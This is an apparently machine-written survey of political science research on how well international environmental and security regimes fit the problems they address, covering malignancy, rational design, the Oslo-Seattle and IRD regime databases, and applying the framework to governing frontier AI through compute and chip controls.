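# Problem-institution fit in international environmental and security regimes

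## What fit means, and what international regimes control

Problem-institution fit is how well the instruments of an international regime match the structure of the problem it addresses. Political scientists developed the idea mainly by studying environmental treaties, whose results vary widely. In *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, the political scientist Oran Young (2011) lists the arrangements for the ozone layer, Antarctica and the Rhine among the successes, and those for climate and desertification among the relative failures. Some of the difference may come from the treaties and some from the problems, since a chemical made in a few factories is easier to control than fertiliser runoff from a great many farms. The same reasoning now appears in debates about frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI models, because several proposals for governing it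 take regimes for nuclear material as their model.

### The basic terms

A regime is the body of rules and procedures by which states govern one issue, usually with a treaty at its core. Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, distinguish a regime from the organisation that runs it, which has offices and a budget, but in ordinary use the word covers both. They call a regime a "dead letter" if its rules exist on paper but the parties do not expect one another to follow them.

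An instrument is a particular measure within a regime, such as a production cap, trade permit, equipment standard or inspection. Its control point is the thing, place or act it applies to.

Problem structure means the features of a problem that make it easier or harder to solve. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, sorts them into four groups: incentives, capacities, information and norms. Incentives vary from problem to problem. Fishing fleets on the high seas all lose when the stock collapses, yet each gains by catching more today. When an upstream state pollutes a river and only the downstream state suffers, the problem is usually harder to solve, because the polluter has no reason of its own to stop. Capacities include money and administrators, which a government may lack even if it wants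 to protect its people's health. Information covers both the science of the problem and whether states can see what others are doing. Norms concern whether people already regard the behaviour as wrong. Mitchell adds the number of actors as a further feature. Researchers call a problem "malign" if each state gains by not cooperating, and "benign" in the opposite case.

Effectiveness is how far a regime changes behaviour or reduces the problem, compared with what would have happened without it. Compliance is a poor substitute, since a state can comply perfectly with a treaty that asks only for what it was going to do anyway. Young gives a formula that some researchers use:

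E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

Here AP is actual performance, NR is the outcome with no regime, and CO is the "collective optimum", the best result the states could have reached together. Suppose a group of states would emit 100 units of a pollutant with no treaty and 20 under ideal cooperation, but actually emits 60. Then E is (60 − 100) / (20 − 100), or 0.5. The 60 is measured, but the 100 and the 20 are estimates of hypothetical outcomes, and much of the disagreement about whether a given treaty worked is about these estimates.

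Fit is how well an instrument suits the structure of a problem. Kellner (2024), in *Cultural fit of institutions*, adds that an institution must also suit the context in which people use it. On a river, for example, rights to a fixed volume of water each year fit poorly, because the claims can exceed the supply in a dry year. Young (2002), in *Matching Institutions and Ecosystems*, observes that the Colorado often runs dry before it reaches the sea. Rights to a percentage of each year's flow fit better, because the claims shrink with the flow.

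### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of the claim about fit is that regimes succeed only where states can control a physical thing, such as a chemical, a shipment or a smokestack. The weak version is that regimes are more likely to succeed when their instruments match the problem, whatever those instruments act on.

One clear success with nothing physical at the control point would refute the strong form, but no single case can settle the weak form, because it is a claim about probability.

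Support for the weak form is easy to find among people who study regimes. In *Intergovernmental Institutions*, a review of research on environmental treaties, Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues conclude that institutions succeed best when their designs fit the problem. They define the problem broadly, including the power and incentives of the states that matter most. For example, under the 1911 treaty on fur seals, Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop their seal harvests completely. Mitchell and colleagues credit the treaty's success to its use of these payments instead of mutual promises of restraint. The fit that mattered was with the states' motives more than with the physical resource. At the local level, *Governance Arrangements That Fit Social‐Ecological Context Are Associated With Fishery Sustainability* (2026) links sustainable fishing to the fit between a governance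 arrangement and its setting, for arrangements that range from cooperatives to individual owner-operators. Because this evidence is local, it is suggestive at most for treaties among states.

The strong form has fewer open defenders, though something close to it appears in writing on AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the case for governing AI through compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Compute is detectable because training needs large installations that use a lot of electricity, excludable because governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and quantifiable because operations can be counted. On this argument, data, algorithms and finished models are much worse targets.

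Young's 2011 review found that a sizable part of the success of environmental regimes comes from activities that are not regulation in the ordinary sense, such as producing shared knowledge about the problem. This counts against the strong form. A defender could reply that shared knowledge helps only when there is something to regulate afterwards. That may be true for pollution, which is one reason to look at security regimes as well.

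Both forms also face endogeneity, because the problem shapes the regime's design and the effects of the two are therefore hard to separate. Mitchell contrasts the limited number of facilities that make ozone-depleting substances with the millions of people who could trade illegally in endangered species. This difference made the ozone treaty easier to enforce, and it also influenced which enforcement provisions states wrote into each treaty. If the ozone treaty did better, the reason may be its design, the small number of facilities, or a design that was possible only because there were so few facilities.

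### What a rule can attach to

Seven kinds of control point cover most international regimes.

- A substance: under the Montreal Protocol, states phase out the production and consumption of listed chemicals that destroy ozone.
- A traded good: CITES, the 1973 convention on endangered species, requires a permit when a listed animal or plant crosses a border.
- A point source, which is a fixed and identifiable outlet of pollution: in 1976 the states along the Rhine agreed to cut the salt that potash mines in Alsace discharged into the river.
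- A facility: inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit declared nuclear plants under its safeguards, the system for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.
- Equipment: large oil tankers must have separate tanks for ballast water, so that the crew has less oily water to dump at sea.
- Conduct: in 1982 the parties to the whaling treaty voted to ban commercial whaling, over the opposition of most of the states that hunted whales.
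- Knowledge: members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, control technical information about making listed items as well as the items themselves.

Most problems offer more than one control point, and states choose among them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that negotiators regulated only the trade in endangered species, tropical timber and hazardous waste. They could have regulated the hunting, the logging or the factories that produce the waste. The control point therefore depends partly on the problem and partly on a political decision.

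Physical things also vary in how easily a regime can control them. Fertiliser in a river is as physical as effluent from a pipe, but it comes from a diffuse source, meaning many scattered places, and an inspector downstream cannot easily tell whose field it left. Mitchell and colleagues draw a similar contrast at sea, where oil pollution is easier to observe than chemical pollution. Rhino horn is physical too, but a smuggler can carry it in a suitcase. It seems to help a regime when few people hold the thing it controls and outsiders can see and count it. Physical things have those qualities more often than ideas do, but many lack at least one. Conduct falls between physical things and ideas, since an act is not an object but often leaves objects behind. A whaling ship, for example, has to land its catch somewhere.

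### How a frontier AI model comes to exist

A frontier model is software, but making one takes a great deal of hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the process in stages.

Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of data, much of it from the internet. They also need algorithms, which here means the methods for building and training a model. These exist as research ideas and computer code. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the software gives the network an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

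Pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres that the developer owns or rents. In post-training, developers then refine the model on smaller, selected datasets and reward it for good answers, which takes less compute and more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

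People measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. If 10,000 chips each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they complete 4 × 10^18 a second, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a compute threshold. The law presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than this amount pose systemic risk, and it places additional obligations on their developers.

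Training a model produces a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

Running a trained model is called inference. A user sends a request, and chips combine it with the model's weights to compute an answer. Inference used to take relatively little compute, but newer "reasoning" systems use more because they work through long intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to post-training and this extra inference compute, and less to model size.

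Deployment is the step in which a company puts the model to use. The company may use it only internally, sell access through an app or a programming interface while keeping the weights on servers it controls, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Once it publishes the weights, it has no practical way to recall the copies. Capability can also spread without anyone stealing the weights, through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the most capable models, since it needs a stronger model to copy from.

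Sorted by the kinds of control point above, the parts look like this:

| Part | Physical? | Nearest kind of control point |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Traded good |
| Data centre | Yes | Facility |
| Data | No, files that anyone can copy | Knowledge |
| Algorithms | No, ideas and code | Knowledge |
| Training run | An act, on hardware | Conduct at a facility |
| Weights | No, one large file | Knowledge |
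| Inference | An act, on hardware that may be anywhere | Conduct |
| Deployment to users | No, a service or a download | Conduct |

The analogy with older regimes is closest, though still imperfect, in the top two rows. A large data centre draws a lot of power and gives off heat that infrared sensors can detect from a distance. But Ansari notes that one cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation from electricity use alone, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

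Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute and chips needed to reach a given capability, so a rule based on the number of chips or operations covers less over time unless someone revises it. Developers can also spread training across several sites, which weakens the link between a powerful model and any one building.

Proposals to govern frontier AI internationally often start from a host regime, an existing regime or type of regime that would serve as a model or take on the new problem itself. Ansari describes one proposal for an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA and an agreement on secure chips modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such plans depend mainly on controlling the items in the table's hardware rows.

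Theory can explain why fit should matter, and statistical studies can test whether it correlates with success across many regimes, but Young cautions that correlations are weak evidence about causes. Case histories can trace causes but are hard to generalise from. Comparing two instruments used on the same problem comes closest to isolating the instrument's own effect. For AI, the record of existing controls, together with measurements of compute, can show how much of the problem hardware captures. Comparative studies of host regimes offer reasoned analogies but no track record.

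## Theory: why an instrument should match the problem

In his 2002 lecture on fit, Young treats it as almost self-evident that an institution should suit the system it governs. A salmon treaty, for instance, cannot succeed if it leaves out a state whose waters the fish pass through. States write these rules themselves and could in principle design them to fit the problem. Young is puzzled that mismatches are common anyway and often persist after everyone knows about them.

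### Where misfit comes from

Some misfit comes from ordinary fluctuation, as with the fixed claims on the Colorado's water. Fisheries have a similar problem when a permit lets a boat fish in an area until the whole fleet has caught its limit. Each owner gains by reaching the fish first, so owners invest in bigger and faster boats, and the fleet ends up with far more fishing power than the catch requires, or it depletes the stock. Young's remedy is again a percentage share, which he calls an "adjustable key". The share adjusts to fluctuation, but it works only if managers set a suitable total each year. Managers of the whaling regime regularly set quotas too high in its early years.

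Other systems change abruptly and without much warning. Rules tend to change in small steps, such as a gradual cut in emissions or a slightly lower harvest, so they suit a climate that warms slowly much better than one that shifts suddenly. The remedy is adaptive management, which combines regular scientific assessment with a quick way of changing the rules. Members of the ozone regime, for example, do not need a new round of ratification to speed up the phase-out of chemicals they already regulate. Young warns that this flexibility also makes it easier for an interest group to change the rules.

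Special interests can also cause misfit. In the nineteenth century, leaders in the western territories of the United States wanted enough settlers to qualify for statehood, partly because statehood would create high offices for them to hold. They promoted systems of land tenure that did not suit the land, and defended them with the doctrine that "rain follows the plow". To counter this kind of misfit, Young recommends sunset clauses, which force the parties to renegotiate at set intervals and give critics a date to organise around. He found few in international regimes. The Antarctic Treaty lets any consultative party call a review conference once the treaty has been in force for thirty years, but none had done so by 2002.

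The last source is social and technical change. In the North Atlantic, the rules for the main groundfish stocks worked well enough until shipyards began to build stern trawlers that could stay at sea for long periods. With the new ships, the rules failed, though neither they nor the biology of the fish had changed. Technical change can also help. More efficient use of the radio spectrum reduces pressure on it and may make elaborate rules for sharing it unnecessary. The remedy is to monitor what people do, but monitoring only provides a warning. The effect of the trawlers was easy to see, yet the cod stocks off eastern Canada still collapsed in the 1990s.

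### Why misfits last

Young gives two general reasons why institutions are hard to correct. First, a better rule is a public good. Every state benefits from it, including those that did nothing to bring it about, so each would like to leave the burden of reform to the others. Second, people build their plans, and even their identities, around existing rules. In the United States, for example, the price of a ranch includes the value of its grazing rights on public land, so a rancher loses money if the government restricts those rights.

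Each remedy also meets its own resistance. Farmers who own a fixed volume of water regard a percentage share as a loss of property, even where the change could leave everyone better off. Adaptive management requires whole organisations to learn, and officials who understand a problem may fail to persuade their superiors. Special interests are few and care intensely about arrangements from which many other people each lose only a little. Monitoring is expensive, and opponents dispute its results. Monitoring of air pollution in Europe did help change the regime there, but Young considers that case unusual.

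A regime that fits its problem well when states sign the treaty can fit it badly twenty years later. How well it fits therefore depends partly on how fast its members can revise the rules.

### Malign problems and the capacity to solve them

Young's account is mostly about ecosystems, while the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal starts from the interests of states. Underdal led a research group at Norway's Centre for Advanced Study in 1999 and 2000. The group's summary, *Explaining Regime Effectiveness*, gives two possible reasons why some international efforts succeed and others fail. Some problems may be easier to solve, or some efforts may have better tools or more skill and energy behind them.

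According to Underdal, a problem can be hard because it is poorly understood or because it is malign. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues list what makes a problem more malign: a gap between what benefits one state and what benefits all, a split between upstream polluters and downstream victims, and a need for some minimum number of contributors before anything improves. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young 2011) divides problem-solving capacity into three parts: the institutional setting, including the voting rules; the distribution of power between states that push for action and those that delay it; and informal leadership.

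This is a theory of difficulty and strength, not quite a theory of fit. In its simplest form, malignancy lowers the chance of success and capacity raises it, whichever instrument states choose. Fit requires that an instrument which works on one problem will do badly on another. In Mitchell's example, an agreement without sanctions may be enough where states need to change their behaviour only a little, but may fail where they need to change it a lot.

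### From the type of problem to the type of rule

Mitchell also objects to putting all problems on one scale from benign to malign, because the scale shows how hard a problem is but not which provisions a treaty drafter should write. He therefore treats incentives, capacities, information and norms separately and draws predictions from each.

His predictions about incentives depend on which of three types a problem belongs to. In a coordination problem, states mainly need to agree on the same course, and none gains by departing from it afterwards. The fishing fleets face a collaboration problem, and the polluted river is an upstream/downstream problem.

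| Type of problem | Example | Monitoring provisions | Sanctions or rewards | Chance that states keep their promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | A shared technical standard | Less careful | Little need for either | Highest |
| Collaboration | Fishing on the high seas | More careful | Sanctions | Lower |
| Upstream/downstream | River pollution | More careful | Rewards | Lowest |

Whether sanctions or rewards suit a problem depends on what each state has to lose. A fishing state that cheats still wants the other fleets to limit their catch, so they can threaten to stop doing so. An upstream polluter gets nothing from the agreement, so its neighbours have nothing they can threaten to withdraw. They have to pay the polluter or link the agreement to another issue it cares about.

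If a government lacks the capacity to carry out a rule because it is short of money or staff, a penalty will not provide them, so Mitchell expects states to offer aid instead. He expects scientific uncertainty to make states slower to change their behaviour and keener to build research into the treaty. Where states cannot easily see what others are doing, he expects more violations and more elaborate monitoring. Strong norms against a practice should make states less likely to engage in it and more willing to accept strict rules. States may ban a harmful activity if an affordable substitute exists, and otherwise only restrain its growth.

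### Rational design

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) turned this reasoning into sixteen testable conjectures in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*. They assume that states design institutions deliberately to serve their joint interests. The conjectures link features of a problem to five features of an institution: who may join, which issues it covers, how far it centralises its tasks, who controls its decisions, and how flexible it is.

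Several of the conjectures concern enforcement. An enforcement problem is severe if a state gains a lot by cheating, and Koremenos and colleagues suggest measuring it by how much weight a state must give to the future before cooperation pays. A simple example shows how this works. Suppose a state earns 3 a year while everyone cooperates, T in a year when it alone cheats, and 1 in every later year, once the others have retaliated. If it values next year's earnings at a fraction d of this year's, it does at least as well by cooperating when

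d ≥ (T − 3) / (T − 1)

When T rises from 5 to 9, the minimum d rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so states have to be more patient for the agreement to hold. According to the conjectures, states in such cases will restrict membership, link the issue to others on which they can retaliate, and give more tasks to a central body.

The effect of uncertainty depends on what is uncertain. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to centralise the collection of information when they cannot tell how others are behaving, since retaliation works only if it targets the right party. They expect states to want flexible rules when they cannot tell how the world will turn out, but flexibility should decrease as the number of states grows, because each renegotiation takes more effort.

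These conjectures can conflict. A strong temptation to cheat favours a small membership, but a dispute over who gets what may be easier to settle among many members, who can trade concessions. Similarly, an agreement on a fast-changing technology would need flexibility, which is harder to arrange among many states. Koremenos and colleagues think states may then rely on centrally supervised escape clauses or create a body that can adjust the terms. So a problem does not always have one matching design, because a treaty that fits one feature of it may fit another badly.

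This work is in some tension with Young's. If states design their institutions rationally, severe misfits should be rare, but Young finds them widespread. Koremenos and colleagues accept that many attempts at design fail because states misread their circumstances. They also point out that commodity agreements usually expire after five to seven years, so sunset clauses may be less rare internationally than Young implied. Most of the disagreement is about what the institution should fit. A fishing treaty that keeps every fleet in business may be a rational bargain for the governments that signed it and still be poorly suited to the fish stock.

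The five features describe the institution but don't specify its control point, such as whether its rules apply to a chemical, a ship or a promise. Koremenos and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they remark that states may choose particular rules partly because those rules are easy to monitor and enforce. Their example is the ozone regime, with its cuts in the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

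### When controlling a thing controls a harm

None of these authors lists the conditions under which a state can control a harm by controlling a thing. Their work does contain most of the parts, and the following six conditions are a synthesis of it:

- The harm needs the thing.
- Few actors make or move it.
- Others can count or detect it.
- Nobody can copy it.
- Lawful users have substitutes.
- The amount needed for harm stays stable.

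The first condition is that a rule must also cover substitutes for what it restricts. Koremenos and colleagues cite a study of airline agreements in which governments that fixed fares also had to stop airlines from competing on food and seat comfort instead. The same problem can arise with treaties that restrict harmful materials. If a poison can be made from either of two chemicals and a treaty restricts only one, its main effect is to make poisoners switch to the other.

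Rules are easier to enforce when there are few makers or shippers, because inspectors can visit all of them and each knows that its own cheating would show up in the total. A trader who is one of a million can assume that nobody will notice. Koremenos and colleagues follow the economist Mancur Olson in expecting enforcement to get harder as numbers grow. They also observe that the number depends on whom one counts. Acid rain from the American Midwest involves two countries but many more firms. A regulator can sometimes exploit this by finding the stage of the supply chain with the fewest firms, since thousands of users matter less if they all buy from five factories.

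Detection matters because most international agreements rest on reciprocity, with each state complying as long as the others do. In the example above, with T at 5, the other states discovered the cheating after one year. If they need two years, the cheat collects its 5 twice, and the minimum value of d rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. False alarms also do damage by leading states to punish partners who kept their word. Koremenos and colleagues note that, for biological and chemical weapons, some states may have no way of knowing whether others are complying.

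The condition about copying has the least support in this literature, probably because goods such as CFCs cannot be copied. Koremenos and colleagues mention pirated software as an emerging international issue, but none of their variables captures how easily it can be copied. If inspectors seize 90 of 100 units of a chemical, the remaining ten can do roughly a tenth of the damage, but if they delete 90 of 100 copies of a file, the remaining ten can supply everyone who wants one. Copying also undermines two of the other conditions, because every holder becomes a potential maker and a count of known copies is a poor guide to how many exist. Bacterial cultures have the same property, even though they are physical objects.

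The condition about substitutes concerns people who use a product for ordinary purposes. If they can switch cheaply, they have less reason to lobby against the rule or buy from smugglers, and states can ban the product outright. Mitchell and colleagues explain part of the contrast between ozone and climate this way, since CFCs had cheap and even profitable alternatives and fossil fuels had no equally good ones. Where lawful use has to continue, a regime must separate it from harmful use, which requires permits, inspections and judgements about intent.

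Whether a substitute helps or undermines a regime depends on who wants it, which is why this condition favours substitutes while the first counts against them. Damage to the ozone layer was a side effect, and a refrigerator manufacturer that changed its coolant had no wish to go on causing it. With weapons the harm is the purpose, and a substitute that helps a hospital or a fertiliser plant comply may also help someone trying to build a bomb. Both conditions are therefore easier to satisfy at once for pollution than for security.

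The last condition comes from Young's point about technical change. Suppose it takes 100 units of a material to do serious harm, and a treaty allows each buyer slightly less than that. If better techniques halve the amount needed every year, it falls to 12.5 units after three years, and a buyer who stays within the limit can have almost eight times that amount. Strictly, the amount needed can change as long as states revise the limit faster.

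States can influence some of these conditions but can do very little about others. They can subsidise substitutes, revise limits, pay for inspectors, and choose a control point with few producers. A treaty cannot make a file hard to copy or eliminate a second chemical route to a weapon, though it can add that route to its list if negotiators know about it. The conditions also apply only to instruments that work by controlling a thing. Where most of them are not met, states may still succeed with payments or shared research, so they do not support the claim that regimes succeed only by controlling something physical.

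### The endogeneity objection

The contrast between the ozone and endangered-species treaties showed that a small number of factories can explain both a treaty's design and its results. Mitchell argues that even the obvious way to address this difficulty can fail.

The usual solution is to compare treaties that address similar problems. For example, a researcher could look only at chemicals made in few factories and ask whether those with binding production caps did better than those with voluntary guidelines. But if problem structure fully determines design, which Mitchell calls perfect endogeneity, none of these chemicals will have guidelines, so there will be nothing to compare. Treaties with different designs would also address different problems, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of design. Perfect endogeneity would mean that institutions have no influence of their own,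 as some realists in international relations believe.

If states always produced the design that suited their problem, every regime would fit, and fit could not explain why some regimes fail.

Mitchell replies that endogeneity is real but rarely perfect, since negotiators choose among constrained alternatives. He proposes studying sets of closely similar problems, using tuna fishing on the high seas as an example. Eight multilateral agreements manage it, although two had never entered into force when he wrote. Similar international fleets catch related fish for a world market, yet states have variously used quotas, minimum sizes, closed seasons and areas, and limits on fishing effort, some binding and some not. Comparing the results of such agreements gives better evidence about instruments than comparing agreements on ozone and elephants. If all the agreements had a scientific committee,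 however, comparing them could not show whether the committees help.

Even among tuna fisheries, the problems differ somewhat and change over time. A fleet may catch less because stricter rules require it, or because better science has convinced its owners that the stock is in trouble. The same science may also have prompted the rules. Mitchell's research on oil tankers avoids more of these difficulties by comparing two rules for the same ships.

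Mitchell and colleagues add two tests. The first is whether a reluctant state with few other reasons to change course did so. This is better evidence of the treaty's effect than a change by the states that pushed for it, which would probably have cleaned up anyway. The second is process tracing, following the documents and decisions to see whether officials acted because of the treaty.

Young's misfits also help here, though he does not use them for this purpose. When stern trawlers arrived in the North Atlantic, the problem changed while the rules stayed the same, so the problem no longer determined the design. This only partly separates the problem from the design, because the trawlers also made the fish harder to protect under any rules. We therefore cannot tell from the decline of the stocks how much of the damage came from poor fit.

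### The danger of circularity

Researchers can easily call a regime well fitted because it succeeded and badly fitted because it failed, but then the claim that fit explains success can never be wrong. This risk is greatest in the theory's bolder statements. In *Whither MEAs?*, the policy analyst von Moltke (2001) calls the fit between problem structure and institutions the "key determinant" of a regime's effectiveness, but he also says that researchers had not yet developed a framework for describing problem structure. Without one, readers can judge the fit only by the result.

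The concept of malignancy has the same weakness. *Regime Effectiveness* (2015) attributes the climate regime's very low effectiveness mainly to the problem being very malign. That seems plausible, since fossil fuels are used throughout the economy and the costs and benefits fall on different countries. But malignancy explains the low effectiveness only if we judge it by facts of that kind, and not by the lack of progress it is supposed to explain.

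The main reply is to measure the problem and the outcome separately. Breitmeier and colleagues report that coders in the Oslo-Seattle project, a database of regimes that Underdal helped to build, rated each problem from 1 (mostly benign) to 4 (strongly malign) according to how the parties themselves saw it. For the outcome, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal argue in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* that researchers should define "effective" before working out how to measure it. Separate scores make it possible to show that the theory is wrong, and in one respect it was. Malignancy was not critical by itself, though it did serious harm in combination with uncertainty.

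This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. The coders worked from case studies of regimes whose outcomes they already knew, and it is hard to rate a problem as easy after watching states fail to solve it for twenty years. Breitmeier and colleagues compared the malignancy scores with those in a second database for regimes that different people had coded, and found no systematic difference. This agreement is some evidence against careless coding, but weaker evidence against hindsight bias, because both groups of coders knew the outcomes.

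### No agreed list of problem features

Measuring the problem separately requires some agreement about what to measure, and scholars have little. Of the three major comparative studies Mitchell reviewed, one brought in problem structure only in its conclusion, and another listed four characteristics of the activity and twelve of the country. The third, from Underdal's group, combined incentives, asymmetries and cleavages into a single concept, malignancy, and treated uncertainty separately. Koremenos and colleagues instead list distribution, enforcement, number of actors and three kinds of uncertainty.

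The concept of fit has drawn similar criticism. *Fit, Interplay, and Scale* finds problems with how Young's framework defines fit and two companion concepts, and with how much they overlap, particularly when researchers try to use them in empirical work. New schemes for classifying problems continue to appear. *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), describes one that sorts them by the complexity of the system and by how far the people involved differ in values, knowledge and power.

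With sixteen features to choose from and a few dozen regimes to explain, an analyst can nearly always find a feature that accounts for an awkward case after the fact. Having so many features also makes analogies hard to check. Von Moltke warned against assuming that a climate regime should copy the ozone regime because both concern the atmosphere. Climate is far more complex, and the measures it needs reach much further into the economy.

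One reasonable reply is that the lists overlap more than their vocabulary suggests, since most include incentives to cheat, the number of actors and uncertainty in some form. Another is that a researcher who compares very similar problems, as Mitchell suggests for tuna, does not need a complete list, because many features, including some that nobody has named, will be roughly the same across the cases.

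The six conditions above avoid part of this trouble because an analyst can check most of them before a treaty exists, for example by counting the factories that make a chemical, pricing its substitutes and testing whether instruments detect it. It is harder to forecast whether the amount needed for harm will stay stable. But the conditions draw heavily on well-known cases, above all CFCs, so the success of the ozone regime cannot also count as a test of them. They need to be tested on cases that were not used to develop them.

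## Statistical studies of many regimes

Two research projects have coded the histories of many regimes as numerical data to test claims about problems and institutions statistically. Underdal's group built the Oslo-Seattle database, and Breitmeier, Young and others built the International Regimes Database (IRD). In 2011 Breitmeier and colleagues ran the same kinds of analysis on both. They learned a good deal about which problems are hard and which regimes do well, but less about fit, partly because their analysis has no variable for what a regime's rules apply to.

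### How the coders scored regimes

The Oslo-Seattle project covers 14 regimes, two of them outside environmental policy (satellite communication and nuclear non-proliferation). Fourteen is too few for most statistical methods, so the team split the regimes into components and into periods before and after a major change. This produced 44 cases, of which 37 were usable. The researchers wrote case studies and then scored each case on simple scales.

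The IRD covers 23 regimes, split in a similar way into 92 "elements". Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, independently scored each of 80 elements, and one expert scored each of the other 12, for a total of 172 codings. But two codings of the same element describe the same history. Some of the 2011 analyses use as many as 135 observations, more than there are elements, so they probably understate how likely it is that chance explains their results.

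The *International Regimes Database (IRD) Data Protocol* (Breitmeier, Levy and colleagues, 1996) sets the rules for splitting a regime into components. A component must have its own legal form, such as a protocol, and differ from the rest in some other way, such as the source of the problem or the target of the rules. The European acid rain regime has separate protocols for sulphur, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds. Components like these share members and much of their politics, which is another reason not to count them as fully separate cases.

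The codebook of the Oslo/Seattle Project (1996) defines a four-point scale for malignancy. A problem scores 3 if one state's activity mainly harms others, and 4 if there is a significant element of competition. Coders rated each problem both on its merits and as the parties saw it, and the measure in the 2011 article starts from the first rating. If the problem is malign, the measure also includes how unevenly the activity is spread among states and whether the same states oppose each other across issues.

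The International Regimes Database (IRD) measure averages the answers to two questions: how incompatible the parties' interests were, and whether states had an incentive to disobey the rules even after the regime was in place. The second answer reflects the regime as well as the problem, because a treaty with strong penalties reduces the incentive to disobey.

The Oslo-Seattle codebook's scale for uncertainty is simpler, running from 1 (researchers know the basic causes and have solid data) to 3 (they have neither).

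The Oslo-Seattle coders scored effectiveness in two ways. They rated the change in behaviour, compared with what would have happened without the regime, from 0 (it got worse) to 4 (major improvement). They also rated how close the regime came to the best technical solution, given what people knew at the time. IRD coders judged how far the problem had changed and how much of the change the regime had caused, and the 2011 analysis multiplies the two ratings. A problem that improved as much as the scale allows (2) scores 8 if the regime has the highest causal rating (4), and 0 if the improvement had nothing to do with the regime. The analysis scores compliance in a similar way, multiplying behaviour by the regime's causal role.

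### Malign and poorly understood problems

Young reports that half of the Oslo-Seattle cases produced changes in behaviour and that 35% played a significant role in solving the problem. In the IRD, regimes had a significant or very strong influence in 52% of the cases where the problem improved. That figure leaves out problems that stayed the same or got worse, so it cannot be compared with the other two.

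Underdal analysed the Oslo-Seattle data and found that when a high-capacity regime dealt with a well-understood problem that was not malign, the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 (a probability of 95%). When a low-capacity regime dealt with a malign and poorly understood problem, the odds were 1 to 8 (11%).

The gap is very large, but it is between two extremes, and many regimes fall between them. A simple tally could give odds of nineteen to one only if the favourable group had at least 20 cases. The 2011 analysis of the same database had only 12 non-malign cases, so the odds are presumably estimates from a fitted model. They also combine capacity with two features of the problem, so they do not show how much each of the three matters.

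Partial correlations separate the factors better. A partial correlation measures how closely two things move together after removing what each shares with a third. If x is uncertainty, y is effectiveness and z is malignancy, it is

r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between −1 and 1. Suppose uncertainty and effectiveness correlate at −0.40, malignancy and effectiveness at −0.30, and uncertainty and malignancy at 0.30. The partial correlation for uncertainty is then −0.34, because a little of the original −0.40 was due to malignancy. Breitmeier and colleagues controlled for one other factor at a time and averaged the results. "Pushers" in the table are states that press for action.

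| Outcome | Uncertainty | Malignancy | Power of pushers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo-Seattle: change in behaviour | −0.36 | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| Oslo-Seattle: problem-solving | −0.31 | −0.12 | 0.21 |
| IRD: compliance | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| IRD: change in the problem | −0.20 | −0.31 | −0.15 |

If half of all regimes faced poorly understood problems and half of all regimes succeeded, a correlation of −0.36 between uncertainty and success would mean that 68% succeeded when the problem was well understood and 32% when it was not. That is a large difference, though uncertainty would account for only about 13% of the variation in success (0.36 squared). With a correlation of −0.11, the success rates would be 55.5% for well-understood problems and 44.5% for poorly understood ones.

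The smaller Oslo-Seattle figures are also very imprecise. With about 32 cases, an estimate of −0.11 is compatible with a true correlation from roughly −0.45 to +0.25, so malignancy could matter a lot in that database or not at all.

Uncertainty is a more consistent obstacle than malignancy. Breitmeier and colleagues also ran logistic regressions, which estimate how several factors, considered together, each affect the odds of a good outcome. In their basic model of compliance in the IRD, a poor understanding of the problem cut the odds of high compliance by a factor of about seven, while malignancy had almost no effect of its own.

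Malignancy and uncertainty are a harmful combination in the Oslo-Seattle data. Breitmeier and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in the International Regimes Database (IRD), for changes in the problem but not for compliance. Part of their evidence is a regression in which neither malignancy nor uncertainty was significant separately, but a variable combining them was. The IRD replication file defines that variable as an average of the two scores, so the same result could occur if each factor did a little harm without making the other worse. A better test would be whether malignancy does more damage where uncertainty is high.

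An interaction between two features of a problem is evidence only that some problems are harder than others, not of which instrument would suit them.

### Rules, power and shared knowledge

The results on design are more relevant to fit. According to Young, a regime's design often matters more than whether its problem is benign or malign. States on generally friendly terms have managed Atlantic tuna badly, for example, while Cold War rivals built a successful regime for Antarctica.

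The regressions give this some support. The basic model, with uncertainty, malignancy, voting rules and power, correctly predicted whether a regime contributed to improving its problem in 63% of IRD cases, compared with about half for a coin toss. For compliance, adding the depth of the rules (how demanding they are) and their density (how many there are) raised a standard measure of explained variation from 0.28 to 0.54. Each step up a three-step scale of depth multiplied the odds of high compliance by between 4 and 10, depending on the model, and the odds of a contribution to solving the problem by between 2 and 4.

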